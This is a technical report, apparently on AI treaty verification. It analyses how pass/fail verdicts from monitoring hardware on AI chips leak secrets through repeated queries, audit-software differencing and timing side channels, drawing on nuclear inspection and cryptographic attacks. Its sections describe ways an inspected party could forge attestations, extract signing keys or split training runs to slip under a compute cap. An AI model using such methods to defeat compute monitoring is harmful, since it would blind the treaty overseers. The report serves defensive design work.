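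The attacks also need fewer queries than they once did. *A Bleichenbacher bit-by-bit oracle attack from partial message knowledge* (García Escartín, 2026) assumes an attacker who already knows the last three bytes of the padded message and a server that reveals whether the first two bytes are correct. Before each query, the attacker searches through about 65,000 multipliers for one that will make the server's answer reveal the next unknown bit. With a 1,024-bit key, recovering the rest of the message then takes fewer than 1,000 queries instead of about a million. A treaty that allowed 100,000 questions because the best known attack in 1998 needed a million would no longer be safe in 2026. This improvement in attacks would not have undermined a limit based on the number of bits the answers can carry.

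### How treaty verdicts differ

Bleichenbacher's attacker can multiply the encrypted secret by any number and have the server decrypt the result. A verifier can only choose which questions to ask, because the prover has committed to its records with hashes and the verifier cannot alter them. At one verdict a day, a million queries would also take more than 2,700 years. But the nine questions that measure a training run would take only nine days, so the cryptographic attacks are more useful for understanding how repeated questioning works than for identifying which treaty secrets are at risk.

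A prover can see every question and who sent it, unlike a server on the internet, which may not know who is querying it. If a treaty set a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a verifier who asked about 3.65 × 10^25 FLOP would have to explain why.

A system can also stop answering after the first bad query, which Vaudenay calls a "bomb oracle." Some versions of TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, behave like this because a padding error ends the session. An attacker then has only a 1 in 256 chance of guessing the last byte of a block before the session closes.

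A treaty could borrow this idea by making the first fail end the routine questions and open an investigation. Binary search would no longer work, since it regularly produces fails. The verifier would have to lower the threshold from the top in 1% steps, which could take 462 questions. A series of n questions could then leak at most log2(n + 1) bits instead of n, because the answers can differ only in when the fail comes, if it comes at all. For 365 questions, the limit is 8.5 bits. The parties would have to apply the rule strictly, because if the verifier could continue until a second fail, 30 questions would be enough for the same search.

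The usual cryptographic fixes are of limited help here. Software can send the same error message for every fault, and the current version of TLS has dropped both vulnerable schemes, but a treaty can't drop the verdict because the hardware exists to provide it. Vaudenay's recommendation to check that a message is authentic before processing its contents is more useful. Verification hardware could likewise refuse to answer any question unless both sides have signed it.

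### Checking old records with new software

The prover in the network-tap design keeps its original traffic, so the auditing environment can run new software on old records. This makes cheating much harder, because a prover who disguises a forbidden training run has to get it past programs that nobody has written yet, and cannot change the record once its hashes have been sent. Auditing would be hard without this ability, because deciding what a workload was for takes judgement and the first generation of auditing software will surely miss things.

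Each new program, however, lets the verifier ask a new question about the same secret. If version 1 passes a record, version 2 fails it, and the only change is an added test for a particular model structure, the verifier learns that the prover's model has that structure. This is a differencing attack that compares software versions instead of accelerators, and an innocent bug fix can have the same effect. A fixed cap sorts finished runs into two groups, but ten different programs could sort them into as many as 1,024, and that number keeps growing with new programs for as long as the records exist.

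The parties could reduce this leakage by running each new version on a large batch of records and releasing one verdict for the whole batch. They could also agree on a date for deleting records. Many secrets lose value with age. For example, a rival would probably learn little from the structure of a three-year-old model, though evidence of military use could stay sensitive for much longer. However, if records are deleted, any violation that nobody has found by the deadline will never be found.

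### Restricting the questions

The simplest restriction is to write the questions into the treaty. If it fixes the cap, the group of chips and the time of the check, and the hardware answers no other questions, each finished run leaks at most one bit. But the right cap changes. Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that as algorithms improve, computations below the original threshold could become dangerous.

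Their basic proposal requires all the approvers, a small group of major states or blocs, to sign every rule change. The requirement is meant to prevent states from abusing the rules for political ends, but it would also let a prover veto a revealing threshold. They also consider a majority or supermajority vote, which protects the prover less. They warn that states could collude against a country that lacks the votes to stop them. Such a coalition could presumably push through intrusive questions as well as harmful restrictions.

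Compulsory updates every three months would let the parties change the cap 40 times in ten years, and nine well-chosen thresholds are enough to measure a run's compute. The treaty can prevent this by judging each run only under the cap in force when it started. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. A ratchet would also prevent the measurement, because a run that passed at 10^26 FLOP is certain to pass at any higher cap. However, the parties could never tighten a rule that proved too weak.

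Joint approval works less well for audit software. A prover that knows its archive contains a violation has a strong reason to veto the program that would find it. The parties could agree in advance that nobody may veto certain kinds of update, such as repairs to a known blind spot. Those kinds would be hard to define precisely, and for this reason Aarne and Petrie are pessimistic about rules that constrain future rules.

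A lifetime query budget limits the damage when the questions themselves are hard to restrict. It has to belong to the record rather than the device, or replacing a chip would reset it. All verifiers who might share their answers have to draw on the same budget, and repeated checks and error messages count towards it. Even so, budgets protect small secrets poorly. In the example at the start, three answers reduce a hundredfold range to less than a factor of two, and five reduce it to a factor of about 1.15. A dishonest prover could also provoke false alarms until the verifier had used up its questions, and then cheat, so the parties would need to reserve some questions for investigations.

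Against differencing, the hardware could refuse any question that overlaps too much with an earlier one. This is harder than it sounds. If the verifier can find the totals for jobs A and B, B and C, and A and C, no two of the pairs share more than one job, yet simple arithmetic gives the size of each:

A = ((A + B) + (A + C) − (B + C)) / 2

The decision to refuse must also depend only on the questions, because a device that refused whenever an answer would be too revealing would reveal the secret by refusing. It is safer to assign every accelerator and every day to one reporting group from the start and never allow regrouping. A prover could then evade the cap by splitting a large run between groups so that each group stays below it. One additional verdict on the whole run would catch this, but it would also reintroduce one overlap.

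### Noise with a guarantee

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that nobody can reliably tell from the answers whether any single item was in the data. Let x and x′ be two sets of data that differ in one item, and let M be the randomized procedure that answers questions about them. For every possible set of answers S, the procedure must satisfy

P(M(x) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) in S)

A small ε means strong protection. At ε = 0.1, the presence of the item changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most about 1.1.

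The hardware can provide this guarantee by adding a random number to the total before comparing it with the cap. The standard method draws the number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The average size of the number, called the distribution's scale, equals the largest contribution an item can make divided by ε. The table applies this method, with ε = 0.1, to the 20,000 accelerators that need 116 days to reach the cap.

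| What the noise should hide | Largest contribution, as a share of the cap | Scale of the noise, as a share of the cap | Chance of a false fail for a run 5% below the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator's work | 0.005% | 0.05% | practically zero |
| One day's work | 0.86% | 8.6% | 28% |
| The whole run | 100% | 1,000% | almost 50% |

Differential privacy can hide a single accelerator from a verifier by adding a little noise to the verdicts, but hiding the run as a whole would take so much noise that the verdicts would be useless. This is because, as Hardt and Ullman explain, it is designed to conceal individual records while letting an analyst learn about the whole population. In a treaty, the prover's secret may be the overall figure for the run, which is the kind of information differential privacy is meant to reveal.

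The guarantee also weakens with each answer, because the ε values add up. 100 answers at 0.1 each have a combined ε of 10 and could change a probability by a factor of up to 22,000. A treaty that used differential privacy would still need a query budget.

### Random errors in a disputed verdict

A false fail is more serious in a treaty than in a statistical survey because it accuses the prover of a violation. Suppose the hardware were designed to reverse 1% of its verdicts. An honest prover with one verdict a day would fail three or four times a year. If one verdict in a thousand concerned a real violation, only about one fail in eleven would be genuine. Verifiers would soon learn to ignore fails, and a cheater who was caught could claim that the fail was one of the deliberate reversals.

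Repeating the check would settle a disputed verdict. If errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, compared with 1% for a single verdict. But an inquisitive verifier would use the same repetition to remove the noise that protects the prover. Randomly reversing verdicts is therefore a bad fit for any answer that can trigger a dispute.

A small amount of noise in the total is easier to tolerate, because it affects only runs close to the cap and a prover can avoid those. With enough noise to hide one accelerator, an honest prover who stays 1% below the cap would get a false fail about once in a billion verdicts, and a violator who goes 1% over would get a false pass just as rarely. The parties would also have to agree on who draws the random number. A prover who controlled it could turn a fail into a pass, and a verifier who knew it could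 subtract it. Each side could feed a secret number into the hardware, which would combine the two and reveal neither.

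## How well have pass/fail instruments kept secrets in nuclear inspections?

Nuclear inspectors have worked with one-bit answers since the early 1980s. A radiation detector can confirm that a container holds plutonium from a weapon, but its readings also give clues to the weapon's design. Engineers therefore surround the detector with an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that keeps the readings inside and shows inspectors only a pass or fail light. *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) sets two requirements. The host, who owns the object and corresponds to the prover, needs a guarantee that no classified data get out, and the inspectors need assurance that the light correctly reflects what is in the container.

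Most of the experience with pass/fail instruments comes from prototypes. Under START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects were not nuclear. Published accounts of the prototypes focus on whether the results were correct and describe no attempt to work out a secret from the indicator lights, their timing or the error messages.

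An early barrier went into service in centrifuge plants that enrich uranium. *Information Barriers*, by Close, MacArthur and Nicholas, describes a monitor that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved for unannounced inspections. It measured the uranium gas in a pipe and reported only whether the enrichment was low, as the operator had declared. In practice it had a third message, for a pipe under vacuum, from which inspectors could learn something about how the plant was running. The barrier was also fairly weak by later standards. It had no electromagnetic shielding, and the screen of the instrument that sorted the gamma rays could be on during a real inspection.

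### Attributes and templates

An attribute check compares a property of the object with a threshold, for example by testing whether the object contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. A template check compares the object's radiation with that of a reference object that both sides accept as genuine.

Template checks need little prior knowledge of the object, but they fail completely if the reference they compare it with is a fake. In *List Mode Inference Using Linear Classifiers for Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, Padilla, Komkov and colleagues (2023) discuss a proposal to pick the reference at random from missiles in service. They object that the host could swap it beforehand, since an earlier missile treaty gave hosts up to six hours' notice of an inspection. Attribute checks can expose a fake reference, but they usually need more sensitive measurements.

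AI chips would need both an attribute check, to compare a computation total with a cap, and a template check, to compare the hash of a chip's software with that of an approved version. The reference for the template check is much less of a problem for software than for warheads, because both sides can read the approved version line by line, while inspectors can't look inside a warhead.

### Three plutonium instruments

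The United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 to find ways for the agency to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the initiative's measurement system, the AVNG. The system counts neutrons and measures gamma-ray energies to check three attributes: whether plutonium is present, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether the mass exceeds a threshold. Its computers have no hard drives and hold classified readings only in memory that goes blank without power. If anyone opens the cabinet during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

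Inspectors see only red and green lights in secure mode, but they can examine all the readings in open mode, which is for unclassified material. The measuring computer receives no signal about which mode is in use, so it can't behave correctly in tests and differently with a real weapon.

Russian engineers built an AVNG and demonstrated it over three days in June 2009. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues report in *AVNG Authentication Features* that American observers sat in a conference room, followed events by telephone and watched the video in the afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, the observers asked the operators to smile and wave at the camera at set times. They also chose which plutonium sample came next, and the displays were consistent with their choices. The demonstration was a good test of the measurements but a weak test of secrecy, because the Americans already knew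 the samples' certified masses and compositions.

Britain and Norway started to develop a simpler barrier in 2007. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes a portable, battery-powered instrument that measures gamma rays and shows a pass if the proportion of plutonium-239 is above a threshold. In 2012 the team tried it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, then changed the analysis to make it more accurate. In 2014 they tested the new version on standard samples and used the results to estimate how often it would give false passes and false fails in a laboratory. They call it a research tool and say several factors would make it hard to use in real inspections.

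The American and British Fission Meter system adds software to a commercial neutron detector. Fission releases several neutrons at once, so the instrument uses neutrons that arrive close together to estimate the mass of plutonium-240. In *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* (2018), Kerr, Decman and colleagues give an example threshold of 25 grams of plutonium-240, which corresponds to about 500 grams of weapons-grade plutonium. The screen shows whether the mass is above or below the threshold. In a 2011 exercise it also showed two graphs, so that users could see the instrument working. The designers removed the numbers from the axes so that the graphs would reveal less, but the shape of a curve still depends on the object, and Kerr and colleagues accept that the graphs might have to be removed.

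In 2013 the instrument overestimated masses by 30%. With that error, it would measure 20 grams of plutonium-240 as 26 grams, and the object would pass the 25-gram threshold. After the team rescaled the model, the average reading was 106 grams for a true mass of 105, with a spread of 10 grams. The software left a file of neutron data on the laptop, and Kerr and colleagues state that the system did not protect the data behind the display. For the 2014 tests, they upgraded the detector to record each neutron's arrival to within 20 billionths of a second. This made faults and interference easier to find, but it also made the computer store far more data about the object.

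### What the designers said about indirect leaks

Whiteson and MacArthur (1999), in *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, list three ways information can get out through a barrier: the intended output, other connections and operations such as power cables and maintenance, and radiated energy such as sound, light or radio waves. Hirsch, MacArthur and Whiteson (2001), in *A Vulnerability Assessment of a General Attribute Measurement System*, add covert signals through switches and push-buttons. Neither document mentions how long a measurement takes. Langner and colleagues discuss duration as a practical matter, because thick containers weaken the radiation and make measurements slower.

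The time a measurement takes can still depend on the secret. The enrichment monitor used a statistical test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so it should finish sooner when enrichment is far from the limit than when it is close. The design by Padilla and colleagues stops after a fixed number of gamma-ray detections so that the result depends less on the strength of the source. But if it stops after 100,000 detections, a source that produces 1,000 a second takes 100 seconds and one twice as strong takes 50. Anyone who timed the measurement could therefore recover the information about source strength that the fixed number was meant to remove.

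Designers paid more attention to errors. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues warned in 1998 that error-checking circuits create an extra path through the barrier, which needs its own protection. Hirsch and colleagues want the system to shut down immediately after any error, which protects the data but makes the fault hard to diagnose. Langner and colleagues had this problem with two prototypes, whose intermittent faults occurred only in secure mode, when no diagnostic information was available. They suggest showing error codes to the host alone, through a one-way connection that prevents the host from tampering with the system. A chip could similarly show error codes only to its owner, although the verifier would still see that a verdict was missing.

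The documents describe repeated measurements as a way to build confidence. In an early scenario in *Information Barrier Functional Requirements* (MacArthur and Whiteson, 1998), inspectors can re-measure any object. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes an American demonstration where Russian visitors chose a sample to be measured again to see whether the result was consistent. None of these accounts discusses what the repeated measurements might leak.

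Repeating a pass/fail measurement can reveal an object's mass because radioactive decay is random, so the readings vary. In an invented example, an object passes if it reads at least 2 kilograms, and each reading has a typical random error of 0.1 kilograms. An object of 2.1 kilograms would pass about 84% of the time. After 100 measurements, an inspector could use the share of passes to estimate the mass to within roughly 15 grams. Random error, which protects a secret in some designs, helps reveal it here. The method works only near the threshold, since an object of 3 kilograms would practically always pass. A chip that counts operations exactly avoids this leak.

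The designers wrote almost nothing about changing the threshold. In 2001 the Trilateral Initiative had not yet settled on a threshold for plutonium mass, and Langner and colleagues expected it to depend on the inventory. The Russian AVNG used 2 kilograms, according to *Testing the AVNG*. A threshold chosen to suit an inventory hints at how much plutonium the objects contain. But the AVNG specification does rule out the threshold search that would measure a training run in nine questions, because operators can only press switches that select a type of measurement, and the software is in memory that nobody can rewrite.

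### A metric for information barriers

Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues, in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*, propose a way to compare barriers. A perfect barrier would leave the inspector's beliefs about the protected fact exactly as they were. This is possible only if the fact is statistically independent of the verdict, which it often isn't. The metric therefore measures the largest average change in belief, in bits:

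I*(Q;Y) = max over f of Σ p(y) × D(p(Q|y) ‖ f)

Q is the protected fact, Y is the barrier's output and f is the inspector's prior belief about Q. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the inspector learns from a particular output y. Like channel capacity, the metric takes the worst case over all prior beliefs.

In the worked case, a genuine object contains caesium-137 and a second isotope, which is either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88. The inspector may learn whether the object is genuine, but not which second isotope it contains. A simulated detector counts gamma rays in one band of energies:

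| Contents of the container | Genuine? | Average counts per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 5 |
| Caesium and cobalt | Yes | 1,510 |
| Caesium and yttrium | Yes | 1,450 |
| Caesium only | No | 1,020 |
| Caesium and too much cobalt | No | 1,750 |
| Caesium and too much yttrium | No | 1,700 |

The barrier shows "valid" if the count falls within a range around the two genuine averages. Both genuine objects pass, but the verdict can still reveal the second isotope if the inspector already knows that the container holds either the genuine cobalt object or the fake with too much yttrium. A pass then points to cobalt and a fail to yttrium. With a wide range, the worst-case leak is nearly 0.8 bits out of a possible 1. A design with a separate range around each genuine average leaked a lot at every setting.

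Reinhardt and colleagues suggest a single narrow passing range, no wider on each side than the typical random variation in the count, because it leaks very little about the isotope. At their count rates, however, a genuine object would fail more than four times in ten after one second of counting, and each failure would look like a violation in an inspection.

The same reasoning applies to chips. If a verifier's intelligence services had narrowed the possibilities to a small military training run or a huge commercial one, a pass under the computation cap would reveal that the run was military. The worked example counts only the words "valid" and "invalid" as output, but the metric can handle several observed quantities, so treaty negotiators could count duration and error messages too.

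### Checking without recording the secret

Barriers hide data that the instrument has already collected. Padilla and colleagues propose an instrument that would avoid recording most of that data. A normal instrument builds up a spectrum, a chart of how many gamma rays arrived at each energy. Theirs gives each gamma ray a set of weights based on its energy, adds the weights to four running scores and discards its record of the gamma ray. The highest score determines the type of material reported. In simulations, the method distinguished weapons-grade material from everything else 83% of the time. Several standard methods that use the whole spectrum did no better, so the discarded data may not be the main cause of the errors. When Padilla and colleagues tried to reconstruct a spectrum from the scores, the result was unrecognisable. That rules out one simple attack, though the scores still contain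 some information.

Zero-knowledge warhead comparison aims to show that two objects match while revealing nothing else about them. In a system from Princeton, the host loads two sets of neutron detectors with the negative of a genuine warhead's image before the inspection. If 300 neutrons would pass through a thick part of the warhead and 800 through a thin part, the host preloads 700 counts behind the thick part and 200 behind the thin part. When the tested warhead matches, every detector ends at about 1,000 and the image is blank. The inspector randomly chooses which set to use on the reference and which on the tested object, so a host who prepared a false negative for a fake would risk exposure. A mismatch leaves a visible pattern, so the system protects only hosts who present a genuine object.

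The preloaded detectors are secret. CONFIDANTE, a system from Sandia National Laboratories, does not need them because it compares the objects during the measurement. Peter Marleau, who works on it, told R&D World that the inspecting party can make the measurement itself without access to sensitive design data.

### A warhead and a chip

Unlike a warhead's design, a chip's workload changes between inspections. The AVNG's three lights can leak at most 3 bits in one measurement, while ten years of daily pass/fail verdicts from a chip could leak up to about 3,650 bits.

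Williams, Frame and colleagues write in *Advances in Information Barrier Design* (2005) that the American prototypes of 1999 and 2000 performed well in one-time demonstrations, but that long-term use would have different requirements. The closest nuclear parallel to a reporting chip is MacArthur and Whiteson's 1998 scenario, in which weapon cores arrive continuously at a storage site, often with no inspector present, and the system archives each red or green result with the container's identity. If the archive also recorded dates, it would show how fast the host was dismantling weapons, even if every result were green.

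Designers of nuclear inspection instruments also rely on controlling the building. Hirsch and colleagues assume that guards watch the inspectors and limit what they bring in. A chip's verifier may be in another country, where it can store every message for years and compare it with satellite images or electricity data. Shielded cabinets and rooms can block stray radio signals, but they cannot hide when an official message arrives.

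The rules about simplicity transfer well to a guarantee processor, which could have a fixed threshold, very few inputs and no way to distinguish a test from real work, and could erase its data after an error. Maintenance is harder to copy. MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues point out that a detector may itself become classified once it has measured a secret object, and the manufacturer's staff would then probably not be allowed to repair it. Williams and colleagues propose stocking cheap spare modules and replacing anything that breaks. With thousands of chips running for years, replacements would be routine, and the verifier would learn of each failure when a new device identity appeared.

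## What does the time a check takes reveal?

Designers of nuclear instruments largely ignored how long a check takes, but computer security researchers have studied timing since 1996 and repeatedly stolen secret keys by timing the devices that held them. The closest comparisons to a treaty device are security chips, web servers and GPUs, the most common kind of AI accelerator.

### Why some checks take longer

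The duration of a check can depend on a secret in at least five ways:

- **Early exit.** A program that examines 1,000 records in order and stops at the first violation answers "fail" sooner if the violation is near the start. The delay shows roughly which record is at fault.
- **Amount of work.** Hashing a model's weights or re-running a computation layer by layer takes longer for a bigger model.
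- **Cached data.** A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. If data from the last check are still there, the next one finishes sooner, which suggests that nothing has changed.
- **Contention.** A check that shares memory or a processor with the AI workload slows down when the workload is heavy.
- **Signing.** Every verdict ends with a signature, and some signing software takes slightly longer for some secret numbers than for others.

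In an invented example, a prover has registered the hash of a model that passed a safety test, and its data centre may run nothing else. When the verifier asks, a guarantee processor hashes the weights in memory at 10 gigabytes a second, compares the result with the registered hash and signs the answer. The steps that don't depend on the model take 0.2 seconds, so

duration = 0.2 seconds + model size / (10 gigabytes per second)

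The prover is honest and the answer is always "pass", but a reply after 7.2 seconds means the model fills 70 gigabytes, as 70 billion one-byte weights would. If the prover later registers a new model and replies start to take 14.2 seconds, the verifier learns that the new model is twice as large and, if checks are daily, which day it went into service. Suppose the model could be anything from 10 to 2,000 gigabytes and the verifier can time replies to a tenth of a second. The verifier can then distinguish about 2,000 sizes, so the timing alone can leak up to 11 bits per reply.

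Even a device that adds random noise to protect the prover can leak information through its running time. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, timed software that adds noise for differential privacy, including a library from Google. To draw the noise, the software simulates coin tosses until one comes up heads, so a larger number takes longer to draw. An observer who had first recorded some typical running times could estimate the noise from a single run and subtract it from the published answer. The attack recovered the hidden value up to 99.65% of the time. A pass/fail verdict gives no published number to correct, but a verifier who knew the noise could still learn from a pass that the total was below the cap minus the noise. Each repeated check with fresh noise would then test the total against a new threshold.

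### Who gains from a leak

In the hashing example, timing reveals the workload, which harms the prover. Timing can also reveal the key that signs the verdicts. A verifier with the key could forge a fail and accuse the prover of a violation, and a prover with the key could sign a pass for a forbidden training run. The prover is much better placed to extract the key, because it has the chip in its building and can request many signatures.

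The device must therefore keep its key secret from its owner. This requirement is unusual for a server, but in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers it unavoidable in a treaty, where the inspected party has physical access to the chips and may influence the companies that make them.

### Stealing a key over a network

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed how small differences in time can reveal a whole key. RSA and similar methods raise a number to a secret power by working through the power's binary digits. In simple software, each 1 requires a multiplication that a 0 does not. The attacker knows the numbers that went in and can calculate how long that multiplication would take for each. Subtracting these times from the measured ones leaves times that are less scattered if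 the attacker guessed the next digit correctly, and more scattered if not. The attacker can then use the same measurements for the following digit, and will notice an earlier mistake because later guesses stop reducing the scatter.

Kocher tested the central step on a 120-megahertz Pentium PC. One calculation took about 0.42 seconds and typically varied by only 0.0002 seconds. With 250 measurements, the comparison identified the right guess 88.5% of the time.

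*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) showed that timing can reveal a web server's private key over a network, although many people had believed that other programs on a busy server would blur the timing. The server was half a mile away, across three routers, and used OpenSSL, whose RSA software had optimisations that defeated Kocher's original method. But the time it took to decrypt a number still changed noticeably when that number passed one of the two secret primes behind the key, so the attackers could find the prime by binary search, like a verifier who keeps changing the threshold. A typical attack on a 1,024-bit key took about 1.4 million queries and two hours, although the difference in timing was only about 0.05% of the total.

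Small changes to the software affected the results unpredictably. Adding six instructions that did nothing changed the timing differences considerably, and a version compiled without optimisations leaked its key after fewer than 359,000 queries. Brumley and Boneh concluded that passing a timing test is poor evidence of safety, because the next patch may bring the leak back. That is a serious problem for a treaty device that receives new firmware every three months. Attack methods also improve. Schindler, Koç and a co-author later made this one more than ten times as efficient.

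*TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) attacked devices much closer to a guarantee processor. A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security component in most modern computers that stores keys and signs attestations. It draws a new secret random number for each signature, and Intel's firmware version signed faster when this number began with zeros. One signature in 16 had a number that began with at least four zero bits, and each of these gave the attacker a little information about the key. With 78 such signatures, the attack recovered the key 92% of the time. An attacker with administrator access could collect that many in less than four minutes, from about 1,250 signatures. Intel's attestation command had a similar leak, which took about 1,040 signatures to exploit.

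The researchers recovered the key from a separate TPM chip made by STMicroelectronics by timing fewer than 40,000 signatures, even though the chip had a security certificate whose requirements explicitly covered timing attacks. They also stole a key from a server that used Intel's TPM to prove its identity, by timing 45,000 connections over a local network. Both manufacturers fixed the flaws in 2019. A Nuvoton chip took the same time for every signature, so the problem is avoidable. Signing times on an Infineon chip varied, but the researchers saw no way to exploit the variation.

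### Attacks by whoever controls the machine

Five years later, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) did find an exploitable flaw in Infineon's cryptographic software. To attack a YubiKey, a small device people use to log in to websites, the attacker opens it and places an electromagnetic probe over the chip to time the individual steps within one signature. One step took a variable amount of time. Infineon had disguised the secret number by multiplying it by a random one, but the random number had only 32 bits, too few to protect it.

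Roche recorded 200 signatures in about five minutes. Six recordings were suitable for the attack, and five of those revealed the key. The analysis took a day, mostly because Roche matched signal patterns by hand. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certifications. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack in two weeks. Newer YubiKey firmware is not vulnerable. An attacker targeting a chip in a flexHEG enclosure would first have to get a probe inside without triggering the sensors that erase the chip's keys.

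Someone who runs the machine may not need to open anything. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an isolated part of a processor meant to hide a program's data even from the machine's operator. Cloud companies already offer TEEs, and some proposals for verifying AI use them. In a treaty, the operator would be the prover. *Lost in the Pages*, a 2025 paper, describes attacks on SEV-SNP, the latest version of AMD's technology. It cites earlier work that found 228 performance counters, which record details of a processor's activity, still visible to the operator's software. The operator can also pause a protected program after each instruction, and the paper uses this to recover confidential program code. A verifier could not rely on such an environment to keep its audit software secret from the prover. Gloria Z points out that performance counters would also be useful for checking declared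 workloads, so removing them would make those checks harder.

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026), Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. The attack starts from a flaw in how the processor loads old firmware and is not mainly a timing attack, although one of the two ways to obtain the seed uses a side channel to read it bit by bit. The attacker needs full control of the server's software but no laboratory equipment. With the seed, an attacker can forge valid attestations for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaw. A prover could then falsely attest that a server was running the approved checking software.

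AI accelerators can also leak encryption keys through timing. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) examined how three generations of Nvidia data-centre GPUs, the V100, A100 and H100, fetch data from memory. The timing of these operations made it possible to recover a complete 128-bit encryption key. If accelerators in a monitored cluster encrypt the traffic between them, a separate component should do the encryption.

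### Reading the workload from a neighbouring chip

An observer can use contention to learn what an AI model is doing without access to its data. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) treated two GPUs in one server as if they were rented to two customers who don't trust each other. The attacker's GPU repeatedly read its own data from the server's main memory and timed each read. The reads took longer when a language model on the other GPU was writing to the same memory. The attacker could estimate the length of the model's answer from how long the slowdown lasted, with a rank correlation of 0.99 between estimated and true lengths. Song and colleagues tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Because some models refuse requests with a short message, the attacker could also tell whether the model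 had refused, with up to 95.5% accuracy.

The attack failed on about a third of newly started models because the attacker could not tell where one answer ended and the next began. It also requires a steady flow of data from the GPU to main memory, and a common commercial set-up that sends data in bursts did not leak measurably. The two GPUs must also share main memory. When they used different memory controllers, the components that manage access to memory, the slowdown fell from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one nanosecond.

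A guarantee processor that reads the accelerator's memory could suffer the same slowdown. Its check would take longer while the accelerator was busy, and a verifier who never had access to the server could detect this from the reply time. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting model weights, excludes contention attacks because they reveal only coarse properties such as a model's size or architecture. That is reasonable for a company worried about theft, but a state may want to hide those properties from a rival.

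### How averaging defeats noise

Random variation in timing comes from networks, other programs and temperature, and a designer can add more on purpose. An observer can remove much of it by averaging. If single measurements have a typical error of σ, the average of n independent measurements has a typical error of

σ / √n

Suppose the replies in the hashing example vary randomly by 2 seconds. The average of 400 replies is accurate to about 0.1 seconds, which gives the model's size to within a gigabyte. Collecting 400 replies at one check a day would take over a year, and the prover may have replaced the model by then. But noise hides large changes much less well than fine detail. A change from 70 to 140 gigabytes lengthens the check by 7 seconds, which the verifier would probably notice in the first reply.

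The square root also means that the number of measurements an attacker needs grows with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attack takes 1,000 measurements when times vary by 10 milliseconds. Adding a random delay that varies by one second raises this to 10 million, but also adds several seconds to the average operation.

These numbers describe particular attacks, and better ones may exist. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Masked Cryptographic Implementations*, use information theory to find a minimum that applies to every attack. For a secret of ℓ random bits and a desired probability of success P, the number of measurements q must satisfy

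q × C ≥ ℓ − H₂(P) − (1 − P) × log2(2^ℓ − 1)

C is the capacity of one measurement in bits, and H₂(P) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability P. If the noise follows a bell curve, C is ½ log2(1 + S/N), the Shannon–Hartley formula applied to a single measurement. When the noise has 100 times the power of the signal, an attacker needs at least 940 measurements to find one 8-bit piece of a key with 90% certainty. If the standard deviation of the noise is ten times larger, the minimum rises to about 93,000, in line with Kocher's rule.

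A similar calculation applies to the attack on Intel's TPM. The number of leading groups of four zeros carries about 0.36 bits of information per signature. An attacker who relied on timing alone would need at least 710 signatures to collect all 256 bits of the key, and the real attacks needed between 1,040 and 1,250, not far above that minimum. A guarantee processor with the same flaw could replace its key after every 100 signatures and leak only about 36 bits of each key. This bound depends on the engineers' model of the leak, so it would not cover a second leak they had missed, such as one a probe could pick up.

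The more often the device signs, the faster an attacker can collect measurements. Petrie and Aarne's frequent "all OK" signals would help an attacker much more than daily verdicts would.

| Attack | Signatures or queries | At one a day | At one a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| YubiKey, with a probe over the chip | 40 | 40 days | 40 minutes |
| Intel TPM, from the same computer | 1,300 | 3.6 years | 22 hours |
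| STMicroelectronics TPM, from the same computer | 40,000 | 110 years | 28 days |
| Intel TPM, over a local network | 45,000 | 123 years | 31 days |
| OpenSSL web server, over a campus network | 1.4 million | 3,900 years | 2.7 years |

Network attacks would probably be harder for a verifier in another country than these figures suggest. The experiments took place on local and campus networks, and Brumley and Boneh considered their attack feasible where network delays vary by less than a millisecond. The verifier would also need to know when each signature began. A prover in the same building has neither problem, so a limit on the number of signatures must also apply to the prover's own requests.

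### Protecting the signing step

Computing a signature takes a small, fixed amount of work, so it is the easiest part of a check to protect. Constant-time code runs the same sequence of instructions and uses the same places in memory whatever the secret is. Braun, Jana and Boneh (2015) warn in *Robust and Efficient Elimination of Cache and Timing Side Channels* that such code is fragile. An instruction that takes a fixed time on one processor may take a varying time on another, and languages such as Java rewrite programs while they run. Brumley and Boneh note that a compiler may delete a dummy calculation because nothing uses its result. A guarantee processor avoids some of these problems because its designers control both the software and the chip.

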